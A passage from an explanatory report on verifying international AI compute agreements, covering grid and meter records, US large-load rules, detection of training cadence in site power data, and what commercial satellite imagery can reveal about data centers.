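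PJM reports a similar loss of about 1,500 megawatts on 17 February 2025, and one more than twice as large as either on 22 July 2026. In the 2026 event, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line out of service at 7:56 in the morning, and 2,970 megawatts of data-center load disconnected at once. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. These figures come from Dominion, the local utility, and add up to 4,069 megawatts. PJM's own measure of total load fell by 3,779 megawatts, from 99,984 to 96,205. Dominion's total is about 8 percent higher, possibly because some of the first load returned before the second disconnected, or because other customers' demand rose in the meantime. The two organizations used different readings and still agree fairly well on a drop this large. The comparison would not work for one ordinary site, because 174 megawatts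 is less than 0.2 percent of PJM's load that morning.

Mughees and colleagues describe a slower investigation that did identify a single site. An oscillation of about 14.7 cycles a second persisted in Dominion's network for months in 2022 and 2023. Several data-center campuses were connected to the affected substations, and Dominion traced the oscillation to one of them using high-speed recorders, which most billing systems lack.

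### New American rules for large loads

Grid operators know less about data centers than one might expect. PJM notes that in the summer of 2026, NERC's mandatory standards still did not apply to computational loads, the industry's term for the demand of servers and related equipment. Most of the relevant rules date from 2025 and 2026, and many were still drafts late in 2026. They are meant to keep the grid stable, but they also require or encourage data centers to disclose information a verifier would want.

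The most interesting list is in a draft alert that went to NERC's trustees in April 2026, which NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) reproduces. It asks network planners to collect from each computational load:

- the minimum and maximum power it expects to draw, and how fast that can change
- the share that goes to IT equipment, as opposed to cooling and other loads
- its on-site generation, and when it expects to use it
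- what the facility is for, with AI training, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary computing as examples, and percentages if there are several uses

The IT share is another way of stating the PUE, which a verifier otherwise has to take from the host. This number also comes from the host, but the host gives it, perhaps years before any inspection, to an engineer who will use it to model how the site behaves in a fault. A host that gave its planners and its verifier different figures would have to explain the difference. It would also have to explain a difference in the site's stated purpose. A company that told its utility the building was for training and now declares only inference has not necessarily lied, since plans change. But the draft also asks planners to treat a conversion to a significantly different use, such as from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, as a reason to repeat their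 studies. If the host followed that procedure, there should be a record of the change.

The alert carries no penalties for ignoring these recommendations. The version of NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) issued in May required companies to report back by 3 August. The draft's questions covered whether companies had adopted the practices and did not require them to submit site data. Utilities and planners would therefore hold the details about individual data centers, though some may never have asked for them. The draft also recommends fault recorders at computational loads to store high-speed measurements during disturbances.

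On 16 July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity in the United States, ordered NERC to file a first set of binding standards by 31 December. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) also directs NERC to write criteria for registering the companies concerned. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026), this means adding a new class of company, the computational load entity, to its rules. NERC (2026) took comments until 18 September on three draft standards, which cover connection studies and modeling data, operational data and communications, and protection and disturbance monitoring. If these are adopted as drafted, companies that run large data centers will have to supply operating data to grid operators by law.

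The registration threshold determines which sites this affects. According to *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation by an engineer at a Texas utility, NERC proposed a threshold of 20 megawatts in April for sites connected at 60 kilovolts or more, then raised it in August to 50 megawatts at 100 kilovolts or more. Texas already had a 75-megawatt threshold, which also applies to factories. NERC projects 79,502 megawatts of American data-center load by the end of 2027. A 50-megawatt threshold would cover 86 percent of that load, and a 75-megawatt threshold would cover 80 percent.

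That coverage is good for keeping the grid stable but less good for checking AI agreements, because the remaining 14 percent comes to about 11,000 megawatts, and a host that wanted to hide its activity would choose to be in that share. At the rate of the earlier example, a site just under 50 megawatts could run almost 29,000 H100s and perform about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, about 18 times the 10^25 threshold. A host could avoid registration by building two smaller sites, and might also avoid it by connecting at 69 kilovolts, a common voltage below the cutoff. Dividing one site among several grid connections would not avoid it, because the draft counts the total at a single location.

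PJM was due to open a registry on 12 October 2026, to which utilities must report customers that use large amounts of power at one site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. FERC had blocked other parts of the plan that would have decided whose power to cut first in a shortage. In its November filing, PJM proposed to define a large load as 50 megawatts or more at one location and to use the registry as a baseline for the service each large load receives. Such a list would be a good place for a verifier to start looking for undeclared data centers, although it would also include other large power users, such as steel mills.

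### Electricity that never reaches the meter

If the example site takes 120 megawatts from the grid and generates the other 54 with on-site gas turbines, the revenue meter correctly reads 120. The line check also shows no discrepancy, because only 120 megawatts came down the line.

American market rules have sometimes made this harder to see. PJM lets some customers subtract generation behind their meter from their load and take grid service only for the difference, a practice called netting. Records for such a customer show the net figure. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) reports a new 50-megawatt threshold for netting, which FERC upheld in June 2026 with an exemption for certain plants that produce both heat and electricity. That month, FERC also told grid operators to address on-site generation and co-location in their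 rules for large loads, so the records may improve.

Co-location puts the data center next to a power plant and connects it on the plant's side of the grid connection, as Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Co-Location Arrangements* explains. The grid's meter then measures only the output the data center doesn't use. If a 1,000-megawatt plant delivers 800 megawatts to the grid, the other 200 could be going to servers, or the plant could be running at reduced power. A meter at the generator would distinguish the two cases, but it belongs to the plant's owner, who is the host's business partner and may be the host itself.

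A revenue meter can also include other customers' power use, because many companies rent space in shared data centers and the meter covers the whole building. The landlord has smaller meters for each tenant, but these are inside the facility. If the building draws 174 megawatts and the host reports using only 120, it can attribute the rest to another tenant. The verifier would need that tenant's cooperation to check the claim.

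If the on-site power comes from gas, the gas company or pipeline operator meters the fuel for billing, usually to within a percent or so. Turbines turn perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, depending on the model and load. To make 54 megawatts at 35 percent efficiency, the host must burn gas at a rate of 154 megawatts. A verifier who sees the 154 but doesn't know the efficiency can place the generation between 46 and 62 megawatts. Adding the 120 megawatts from the grid gives a total of 166 to 182, an error of about 5 percent. For a site that runs entirely on on-site gas generation, the error would be about 14 percent, unless the verifier can identify the turbines and look up their efficiency.

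Emissions records provide a weaker check. Burning natural gas releases about 180 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of fuel, so the turbines in the example would emit 28 tonnes an hour. Large American power plants have to monitor their emissions continuously, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes hourly figures. But the federal program mainly covers generators above 25 megawatts that sell electricity, so it can miss a row of small turbines that serve one customer. The plant's operator also runs the monitoring equipment, subject to audits, and gas plants may calculate their emissions from a fuel meter. In that case, comparing emissions with fuel use adds very little evidence, because both figures come from the same reading. Solar panels, batteries charged from them and nuclear reactors leave no fuel bill or exhaust, although a solar farm large enough to be useful is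 hard to overlook.

In Memphis, the AI company xAI ran gas turbines at its Colossus data center before the grid connection was ready. By May 2025, the city's utility had about 150 megawatts available for the site. This public figure was the most power Colossus could draw from the grid. It did not show how much power the site used, because it was a capacity rather than a meter reading and excluded the turbines. Company statements would not have been enough to establish the site's power use either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which uses Colossus as one of its two case studies, concludes that announcements, permits and official timelines are not reliable enough by themselves.

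### Who can see the records, and who controls them

Most of these records are confidential. Hourly load data could show a rival how fast a data center is expanding, and network data could show an attacker which substation to hit. Utilities therefore treat customers' usage as private, and grid operators publish mostly regional totals. In its draft alert, NERC promises to protect confidential information and anonymize its report to FERC. A domestic regulator could get legal power to demand the data, but a foreign government would depend on an agreement.

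The simplest arrangement would be for the host to authorize its utility to send the interval readings straight to the verifier, so that the host never handles them. The gas company could do the same. A host worried about commercial secrets could ask for monthly totals instead, which are enough to calculate the energy ceiling. The verifier should also ask for the settlement records and the flows on neighboring lines, because it can't cross-check a single series of meter readings, even if authentic, without other data. Because those flows also reveal information about other customers, the grid operator may prefer to run the comparison itself and report the result.

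The checks described so far assume that the host, the utility and the market operator have different interests, which may not be true when the host is a state. State Grid, which delivers electricity to most of China, belongs to the Chinese government. Public ownership is common elsewhere too. The city of Memphis owns the utility that supplies xAI, and that utility buys its power from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation. A government that wanted to hide computing at one of its own sites could tell the utility to change the meter reading, the grid operator to change the line flows and the market operator to change the accounts. The readings would still have to balance, but one organization could make them balance, so their agreement would be no stronger evidence than a single statement from that government. This is a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several apparently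 separate checks fail together.

National totals offer little help. A government cannot freely invent its electricity imports and exports, because each country normally has a meter at its own end of a shared power line. But the data center is too small to stand out in national demand. Its 174 megawatts are 0.2 percent of PJM's average load of 94,507 megawatts (Bashir et al.), a difference small enough to attribute to the weather.

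To forge the records convincingly, the state would still have to alter readings from several substations for every interval, keep them consistent with the weather and with outages that customers remember, and trust the engineers involved to stay quiet. Building a power plant next to the data center would be easier, because the state would not have to alter the grid's records. A verifier dealing with such a state could ask to install its own sealed meter and instrument transformers on every power cable into the site, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency installed cameras at the doors of Natanz. The state would have to consent, and someone would still have to check for undeclared cables or generators.

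## Can a power meter tell training from inference?

If a verifier installs its own meter at the site boundary and takes several readings a second, it can record how the power changes from moment to moment as well as the total energy used. A large training run changes its power more regularly than inference does. If the company that claimed to have used its 50,000 chips only to answer customers' requests had instead used most of them for one training run all month, the site's power would probably have risen and fallen about once a second throughout.

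### Why training power rises and falls

A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips. In each iteration, every chip processes its share of the training examples and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange these results over the network, combine them and update the parameters. No chip can start the next iteration until the exchange finishes. A chip draws a lot of power while it calculates and less while it waits for data. Because all the chips do this at nearly the same time, their combined power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern called the iteration cadence.

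Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled the cadence of training to see whether it could make a power grid oscillate. They used values from published measurements, with a cadence of 0.5 to 1.5 hertz (cycles per second), a calculating phase that fills 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and a power drop of about 30 percent during the exchange. Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model using less data, has a slower cadence of 0.3 to 0.7 hertz and a much deeper drop.

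The site in the earlier example holds 100,000 H100s, each drawing up to 700 watts. If they are all training one model, a 30 percent drop in chip power cuts the load at the site boundary by about 23 megawatts, assuming that the power supplies lose a tenth of what they draw. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that the chips fall all the way to idle and puts the swing at 67 megawatts. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows a similar pattern in smaller-scale measurements, with the power of eight servers dropping together at regular intervals while they trained a 70-billion-parameter model.

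Inference has no such schedule, because requests arrive whenever users send them. A server produces its answers a word or word fragment at a time, and at every step it can drop finished requests and take on new ones, so the steps vary in length. It also doesn't have to wait for servers that are answering other people. When the power draw of many servers fluctuates independently, most of the fluctuations cancel. The total power of 10,000 independent servers varies only about 100 times as much as that of one server, compared with 10,000 times as much if the servers are synchronized.

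In a study of cloud data centers cited by Vercellino and colleagues, Patel and colleagues found that training came within about 3 percent of the available power because the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21 percent unused even though individual servers had high peaks.

### A simulated facility and two hypotheses

In October 2026, Kimpson and colleagues tested whether a meter at the site boundary could detect the cadence of training. They had no recordings from a real AI data center, so they simulated one. One large job accounts for 90 percent of the simulated facility's peak AI power. Four small training runs share another 5 percent, and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. This split comes from Ko and Zhu, who describe it as an educated estimate for sites that train the largest models.

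The verifier must choose between two hypotheses. Under the null hypothesis, the host is honest and the large job is inference. Under the alternative, the large job is training. The small jobs run in both cases, so a few weak cadences are always present, and the detector must not raise an alarm over them.

Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues built their own model from published descriptions of how servers handle requests. It combines a steady load, random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 hertz, and short bursts of power when the servers read new prompts. They deliberately made it noisy by treating all the inference as one serving system instead of many independent ones, whose fluctuations would partly cancel. As a result, the simulated inference fluctuates more than the simulated training in the frequency range the detector searches, and a detector that measured only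 the size of the fluctuations would mistake each for the other.

### Following a cadence that drifts

Training runs speed up and slow down, which makes the cadence harder to find than if it stayed at one frequency. Every iteration has to wait for the slowest chip, so one overheated chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore added a random drift to Ko and Zhu's model. To follow the drift, they borrowed a technique developed for tracking ships by sound and later used to search for gravitational waves.

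The detector works on five minutes of readings at a time. It cuts the 300 seconds into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each starting 8 seconds after the one before. A Fourier transform then splits each frame into its frequencies. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 of a hertz apart, so the search range of 0.3 to 1.7 hertz contains 23 frequency bins. The result is a spectrogram, a grid that gives the strength of each frequency in each frame.

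Next, the detector divides each value in the grid by the median of its frame and takes the natural logarithm to get the contrast, L. A bin of median strength has a contrast of 0, and a bin 7.4 times as strong has a contrast of 2. If all the site's fluctuations grow by the same factor, the contrast stays the same, so a busier hour doesn't look like a training run.

A training run should show up in the grid as a line of strong bins that moves slowly up or down from frame to frame. The detector looks for the path through the grid with the highest score:

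V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(j, kⱼ) − λ × Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

Here N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j, and the maximum runs over all paths. The first sum adds up the contrast along the path. The second adds up the number of bins the path moves, and λ is the penalty for each bin moved, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. Suppose a cadence has a contrast of 2 in all 36 frames and drifts by nine bins over the five minutes. Its score is (72 − 9) ÷ 36 = 1.75. Noise also has strong bins, but they are scattered over the grid, so a path that jumps between them loses most of its gains to the penalty.

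There are 23^36 possible paths, or about 10^49, which is too many to check individually. The Viterbi algorithm works through the frames in order and keeps only the best path to each bin. It can discard the others because all paths to the same bin have the same options from there on, so a worse path can never become better than the best one. This takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons.

The detector finds a best path even in pure noise, so the verifier needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues ran the detector on simulated windows in which the large job was inference and set the threshold at about 0.91, the score that only 1 percent of those windows exceeded. One of their inference windows scored 0.73.

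At that threshold, the detector flagged every training window when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 hertz. It flagged 99 percent at 0.8 hertz and 96 percent at 1.5 hertz, a drift wider than the entire search range. A simpler test for a peak at one fixed frequency flagged 98 percent of windows with no drift, but only 59 percent with a drift of 0.1 hertz and 23 percent with 0.4 hertz. Another standard fixed-frequency test never flagged more than 3 percent. An ideal test given the exact statistics of both simulated workloads flagged every window, so the detector's rate was at most 4 percentage points lower without that information.

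These rates come from 200 windows of each kind, so the 1 percent false-alarm rate represents two windows. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be from about 0.3 to 3.6 percent.

The method needs far less information from the host than a calculation based on total energy, because it doesn't use the PUE, the chip's efficiency or the compute utilization. A constant load, such as lighting, doesn't affect the result because the detector responds only to changes in power.

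### How fast the meter must read

To record a cycle, a meter needs at least two readings, one near the high point and one near the low point. With fewer, the cycle appears at a false, lower frequency, just as a wheel in a film can seem to turn slowly backwards. Since the search range ends at 1.7 hertz, the meter should in principle take at least 3.4 readings a second.

In the simulation, two readings a second were enough. At that rate, a cadence of 1.3 hertz shows up at 2 − 1.3 = 0.7 hertz. That frequency is wrong but still within the search range, and the detector only has to establish that some cadence is present. This doesn't work if the meter filters out frequencies it can't represent properly, as many good instruments do. A verifier with such a meter needs the full 3.4 readings a second.

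One reading a second is too slow to detect most training cadences reliably. At that rate, a cadence of 0.9 hertz appears at 0.1 hertz, below the search range. Only cadences under 0.7 or over 1.3 hertz appear within the search range, and they make up 40 percent of the range that Ko and Zhu give for training. The simulated detection rate fell to 33 percent, close to what this arithmetic predicts.

The meter must also avoid averaging over too long a period. Most meters report the mean power over some interval, and if the interval lasts exactly one cycle, every reading contains one full high phase and one full low phase. All the readings then come out the same. In general, averaging over τ seconds multiplies a fluctuation of frequency f by

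|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

Averaging each reading over half a second preserves 64 percent of the amplitude of a 1-hertz power oscillation, while averaging over one second removes the oscillation entirely. At 1.5 hertz, half-second averaging preserves only 30 percent. The detection rate was 94 percent with half-second averaging and 32 percent with one-second averaging, even when the meter took 20 readings a second. The meter therefore needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

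A revenue meter averages over about 15 minutes, which is 900 cycles at 1 hertz. Averaging over that many cycles shrinks a swing at least 2,800-fold, so the example site's 23-megawatt swing would change the readings by a few kilowatts, far below the meter's accuracy. Grid telemetry with a reading every four seconds can't represent cycles shorter than eight seconds. The high-speed recorders Dominion used to trace a 14.7-hertz oscillation to one campus would be fast enough. But the detector needs a continuous record, so a recorder that saves data only during grid disturbances wouldn't work.

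Reading the meter much faster than this gains little at the site boundary. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026), a review of the evidence behind such models, explains that a chip can change its power within microseconds, but its power supply responds over one or two cycles of the alternating current. Changes in the whole facility's power therefore take roughly 50 milliseconds or more, which removes most of the fine detail but leaves a one-second cadence almost unchanged.

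### A host that tries to hide its training

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated hosts that know how the detector works and try to disguise the cadence. In 43 of the 46 settings they tested, the detector still flagged at least 95 percent of the five-minute windows. In the runs that were hardest to detect, it missed 73 percent of windows.

But training a large model takes far longer than five minutes, so a verifier can combine the evidence from many windows. If it raised an alarm whenever one window exceeded the threshold, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site, because a day has 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues instead converted each score into a factor that averages about 1 when the site is honest, and multiplied the factors as the day went on. The verifier raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. If the windows are independent,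 an honest site has at most one chance in 1,000 of reaching that value, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, the product reached 1,000 three times.

With this rule, the detector caught 44 percent of the hardest runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Nearly all the remaining runs would have escaped detection however long the verifier watched.

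In tests with a small language model, the most effective ways of hiding training also increased the computing needed to reach the same quality by 93 to 267 percent. Tuning the training settings separately for the honest and hidden runs reduced the lower figure to 81 percent. The model had only 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models, and nobody has measured the increase at full scale.

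Whether that overhead would deter anyone depends on the size of the run. At the rate assumed earlier, the example site performs 10^25 FLOP in about 35 hours. A 93 percent overhead would stretch this to less than three days, which a host determined to break an agreement would probably accept. A three-month run on the whole site would take almost six months. The overhead therefore works best as a deterrent against the largest runs, and it does much less to deter a host with a huge site who wants to slightly exceed a low threshold.

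### Other causes of a regular cadence

A high score shows that the site's power has a persistent cadence, but loads other than training can cause one too. Kimpson and colleagues tested three more elaborate classifiers on five simulated loads that were not training, including a repetitive scientific calculation, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and the automatic controls that manage a chip's power. Each classifier labeled all five loads as training in at least 97 percent of cases. Better software would not solve this, because no detector can distinguish loads that produce the same power readings.

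Some of these loads occur at honest sites. On a single A100, the researchers measured a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz that came from the chip's own power management. This cycle would probably matter less at a large site, because the controllers on separate chips are not synchronized and their cycles would largely cancel out. Honest inference can also be periodic. A host might process millions of documents overnight in equal batches, or reserve a group of servers for reading prompts and keep them constantly busy.

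Gravitational-wave observatories have a similar problem with their own equipment, and they keep a catalog of known false signals. A verifier could make one for each data center, but would need access to the hardware. To set the threshold for real conditions, it would also need recordings from the site made while no training was running. The host would have to provide those periods, and the verifier would have to confirm by some other means that no training took place during them.

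If an agreement allows fine-tuning, or training below some threshold, the verifier should expect to find cadences even at an honest site. The detector cannot identify which job produced a cadence or measure how much computing that job has done. For the amount of computing, the verifier needs the energy total, which sets only a loose limit.

The detector is also likely to miss some training runs. In asynchronous training, groups of chips work without waiting for one another, so they may have no shared cadence. Very large runs can also have cadences below the search range. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* gives iteration times of one to ten seconds, and a ten-second iteration has a cadence of 0.1 hertz. The verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames, but it would then have to watch for longer, because only eight 64-second frames would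 fit in a five-minute window.

### Does the cadence survive in a mixed load?

A site meter measures the combined power of everything behind it, which could strengthen the cadence or hide it. Chips working on the same job strengthen it. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares measured traces from single servers with one from a rack of servers that were training together. Less than 4 percent of the single servers' power variation was between 0.2 and 1 hertz, compared with 30 percent of the rack's. The rack had 70 percent of its variation between 0.1 and 5 hertz. When the model treated the servers as independent, the share between 0.2 and 1 hertz fell to 12 percent. The rack trace is only 152 seconds long and has no absolute scale, so it is evidence for the cadence's frequency but not its size.

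*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes this effect across a whole data center, where power draw swings widely when most of the chips work on one training job. The engineers were concerned enough about the grid and their own equipment to write software that steadies the load.

Several training jobs at one site make the power signal harder to read, because each job's power use rises and falls at its own rate. According to *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026), these swings can reinforce or offset one another depending on their relative timing. Ten equal jobs with random timing would produce a combined swing about three times that of a single job, spread over ten frequencies. In the simulated facility, by contrast, one job takes 90 percent of the power. Kimpson and colleagues also tested a mix in which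 unrelated work took half the load, and their three classifiers still detected every training run.

For a verifier, the hardest ordinary case is probably a training run on a small part of a site that mostly does inference. Suppose 10,000 of the example site's 100,000 chips are training and the others answer requests. The training swing is about 2.3 megawatts. If each of the 11,250 inference servers fluctuates by 40 percent, as the simulated inference does, but independently of the others, their total fluctuates by only about a quarter of a megawatt, spread over many frequencies, so the training cadence should stand out clearly. A run on 1,000 chips would swing by about 0.2 megawatts, and the meter's own noise could hide it in a five-minute window. These estimates are rough and assume the servers fluctuate independently, but they suggest that a site meter might detect the 10,000-chip run that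 a 10 percent error in the energy total would hide.

The overall steadiness of a site's power draw is much less useful than its cadence for telling training from inference. In *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026) used records of 98,000 jobs and 44 million requests to simulate data centers in which queued jobs and inference share the same chips. The queued jobs filled the gaps that inference left, so power varied least when neither kind of work dominated. Two very different mixes can therefore draw equally steady power. Their model follows power over periods of 15 minutes or more, so it does not test the one-second cadence.

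No published study has tested the detector on a real facility. Ko and Zhu could compare their training model only with public traces and the judgment of researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Meta, who found it consistent with their experience. Nobody has checked the inference model of Kimpson and colleagues against measurements. Most public recordings are on a much smaller scale. Those in *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), for example, include a fine-tuning job on four H100s and a model running on one. Such small recordings are a poor substitute because the exchange between chips causes most of the drop in power. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the cadence changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts. The detection rate of 96 percent or more is best read as a reason to test the method at a real site.

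### Batteries between the chips and the meter

Energy storage could remove the cadence before it reaches the meter. A battery or capacitor bank charges while the chips exchange results and discharges while they calculate, so the grid supplies a nearly constant load. If the chips calculate for 70 percent of each one-second cycle, smoothing the example site's 23-megawatt swing takes only about 1.4 kilowatt-hours of storage for all 100,000 chips. But the equipment must handle several megawatts and repeat the cycle 86,400 times a day, which wears out batteries and wastes some energy each time.

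Data centers have good reasons to install such equipment even if they have nothing to hide. The American utility Southern Company limits the fluctuations of a facility's power to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 hertz, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?*. The example site's 23-megawatt swing has a main component of roughly 9 to 15 megawatts, depending on how long the chips calculate in each cycle, so the site might well need smoothing to comply. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a power supply for server racks that turns changes lasting milliseconds into gradual ones lasting 30 seconds or more. At a site full of such racks, a meter at the boundary would probably record no cadence.

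Most sites cannot yet fully smooth the power swings from training. Data centers already have batteries for power cuts, but these hold only minutes of energy and are not intended for constant smoothing, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026). The paper describes dedicated battery systems as promising but their control as an open problem. Partial smoothing also leaves a detectable signal. A host that reduced its swings to just under Southern Company's limit would still have swings of nearly 10 megawatts, while the half-percent meter noise used in the simulation would be less than 1 megawatt at this site.

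The verifier therefore cannot take a flat load as proof that nobody is training, or as a sign of cheating. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between the energy storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge at the same rhythm it removes from the load. This is easy to accommodate if the storage has its own building. If it is inside the racks, as with EasyRider, the verifier has to measure among the servers and no longer has a signal from outside.

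### Measurements closer to the chips

Three other studies from 2026 measured real chips at close range. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200, a later Nvidia chip, and took ten million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The clearest sign of training was a short dip in power when the chip updated the model's parameters, a step that depends more on memory than on calculation and does not occur in inference.

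Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that chips report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and identified training with 98.2 percent accuracy. A site meter would fail at their rate of one reading a second, but that rate was enough here because the measurements describe each chip separately and include much more than power.

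In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current that one H200 drew during the declared work and flagged anything that departed from those recordings, so the verifier needs no examples of forbidden training. The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of training windows.

| Study | Place of measurement | Readings per second | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
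| Kimpson and colleagues | Site boundary | 2 or more | Simulated facility | At least 96% of training windows detected, 1% false alarms |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply cables of one chip | 10 million | 930 recordings, one H200 | 97% accuracy across three kinds of work |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from the chip itself | 1 | 1,404 runs, nine chip types | 98.2% accuracy, training or not |
| Kimpson | Supply cable of one chip | 200,000 | 23.4 hours, one H200 | At least 99.9% of training windows detected |

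The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The three close-range studies benefit from real data, and their methods seem to detect disguised training fairly well. Gargiulo and Kulp caught at least 99 percent of it for three of the four disguises they tried, and 48 to 88 percent for the hardest. Adding a rule based on the dip in power raised detection for the hardest disguise to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. Rahman and Tajdari reached 43 to 87 percent on their hardest cases.

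All three methods depend on access that the host controls. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the host cannot tamper with the chips' own readings, and Stuxnet shows how that assumption can fail. A clamped probe avoids the problem, but somebody has to install it inside the server and guard it. Kimpson's monitor also needs honest recordings of the declared work. When a kind of declared work was missing from part of the recordings, the monitor could miss all 188 hidden training episodes in the test without raising an alarm.

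False alarms also make it hard to monitor every chip at a large site. With complete recordings, Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, probes on all 100,000 chips of the example site would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier could check a random sample of chips, or respond only when many chips trigger alarms together. One meter at the site boundary avoids this problem because it takes a single measurement of the combined load.

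## What can ordinary satellite and aerial images show?

A verifier can get meter readings only if the host, the utility or a court agrees to release them, but can buy satellite images without anyone's permission. Commercial operators sell the images to anyone, and the host can't stop a satellite from passing overhead. Ordinary satellite images, called electro-optical images, record reflected sunlight at visible and near-infrared wavelengths. They show roofs, yards and outdoor machinery in daylight and clear weather, but nothing inside a building.

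### What each resolution reveals

The resolution of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The table compares four satellite systems, and the resolutions of the three commercial ones come from Quartz (2026). The third column gives the width in pixels of a 5.5-meter fan, the size used on the cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha.

| Resolution | Satellites | Width of a 5.5 m fan | What an analyst can identify |
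|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Sentinel-2 (free) | half a pixel | cleared land, new roads, large roofs |
| 3 m | PlanetScope (daily) | 2 pixels | outlines of halls and equipment yards |
| 50 cm | SkySat | 11 pixels | substations, rows of generators, cooling towers and their fans |
| 31 cm | WorldView-3 | 18 pixels | small fans on individual chillers |

Images with ten-meter resolution are detailed enough to follow the early stages of construction. Plants reflect near-infrared light more strongly than bare soil does, so a freshly cleared site stands out. Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, uses Sentinel-2 images this way and controls for the season so that winter plant loss isn't mistaken for land clearing.

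At a resolution of 50 centimeters, an analyst can usually tell what a building is for. The data hall tends to be the largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof. Warehouses look similar, but have trucks and loading areas along their edges. Epoch AI looks for the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation around the hall. The generators are narrow boxes in neat rows and, unlike the cooling units, have no fans on top. An American substation is a gray slab with steel frames, transformers and cables. In China and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), substations are often inside buildings, so an analyst who has studied only American sites could miss them.

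Counting the fans on air-cooled chillers requires images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel. These chillers use a refrigerant to cool the data hall's water and blow the heat into the air through many small fans, 24 per unit at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. A fan 90 centimeters across is less than two pixels wide at 50 centimeters per pixel and about three pixels wide at 31.

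Aircraft and drones can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but they have to fly through the host country's airspace, and a government that runs the site can refuse permission. Satellites may eventually come close to the same detail. The American company Albedo has a license to sell images at 10-centimeter resolution, though its first satellite, launched in March 2025, never delivered them at scale. US licensing also gives the US government some control over American suppliers, so a verifier checking on that government would want pictures from a European supplier as well.

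According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars. Governments can easily afford this, though it is expensive for a volunteer. Cloud cover is a bigger obstacle, and in rainy regions it can leave long gaps between usable images.

Sources disagree about how well images can reveal undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider satellite detection reliable above about 10 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. In the one success that Epoch AI describes in detail, its researchers had already read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched the county for cleared land and recognized the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in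 Indiana. Even if detection is reliable above 10 megawatts, a violation could go undetected. At the rate of the earlier example, a 10-megawatt site could run about 5,700 H100s and perform 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, more than three times the 10^25 threshold.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI's cooling model is the most developed method for making numerical estimates from images. It relies on the fact that a data center must be able to remove all the heat its equipment produces. The more air a cooling unit can move, the more heat it can remove, and the size and number of its fans are a good guide to how much air it can move.

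An analyst begins by identifying the type of equipment, because a cooling tower, which evaporates water, removes far more heat per fan than an air-cooled chiller. The next step is to count the units and fans, and to measure the fans' diameter and the area each unit covers. Epoch's researchers collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical relationship between these visible features and the rated capacity, with separate versions for chillers and towers. This gives a capacity per unit. The rest is arithmetic:

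cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

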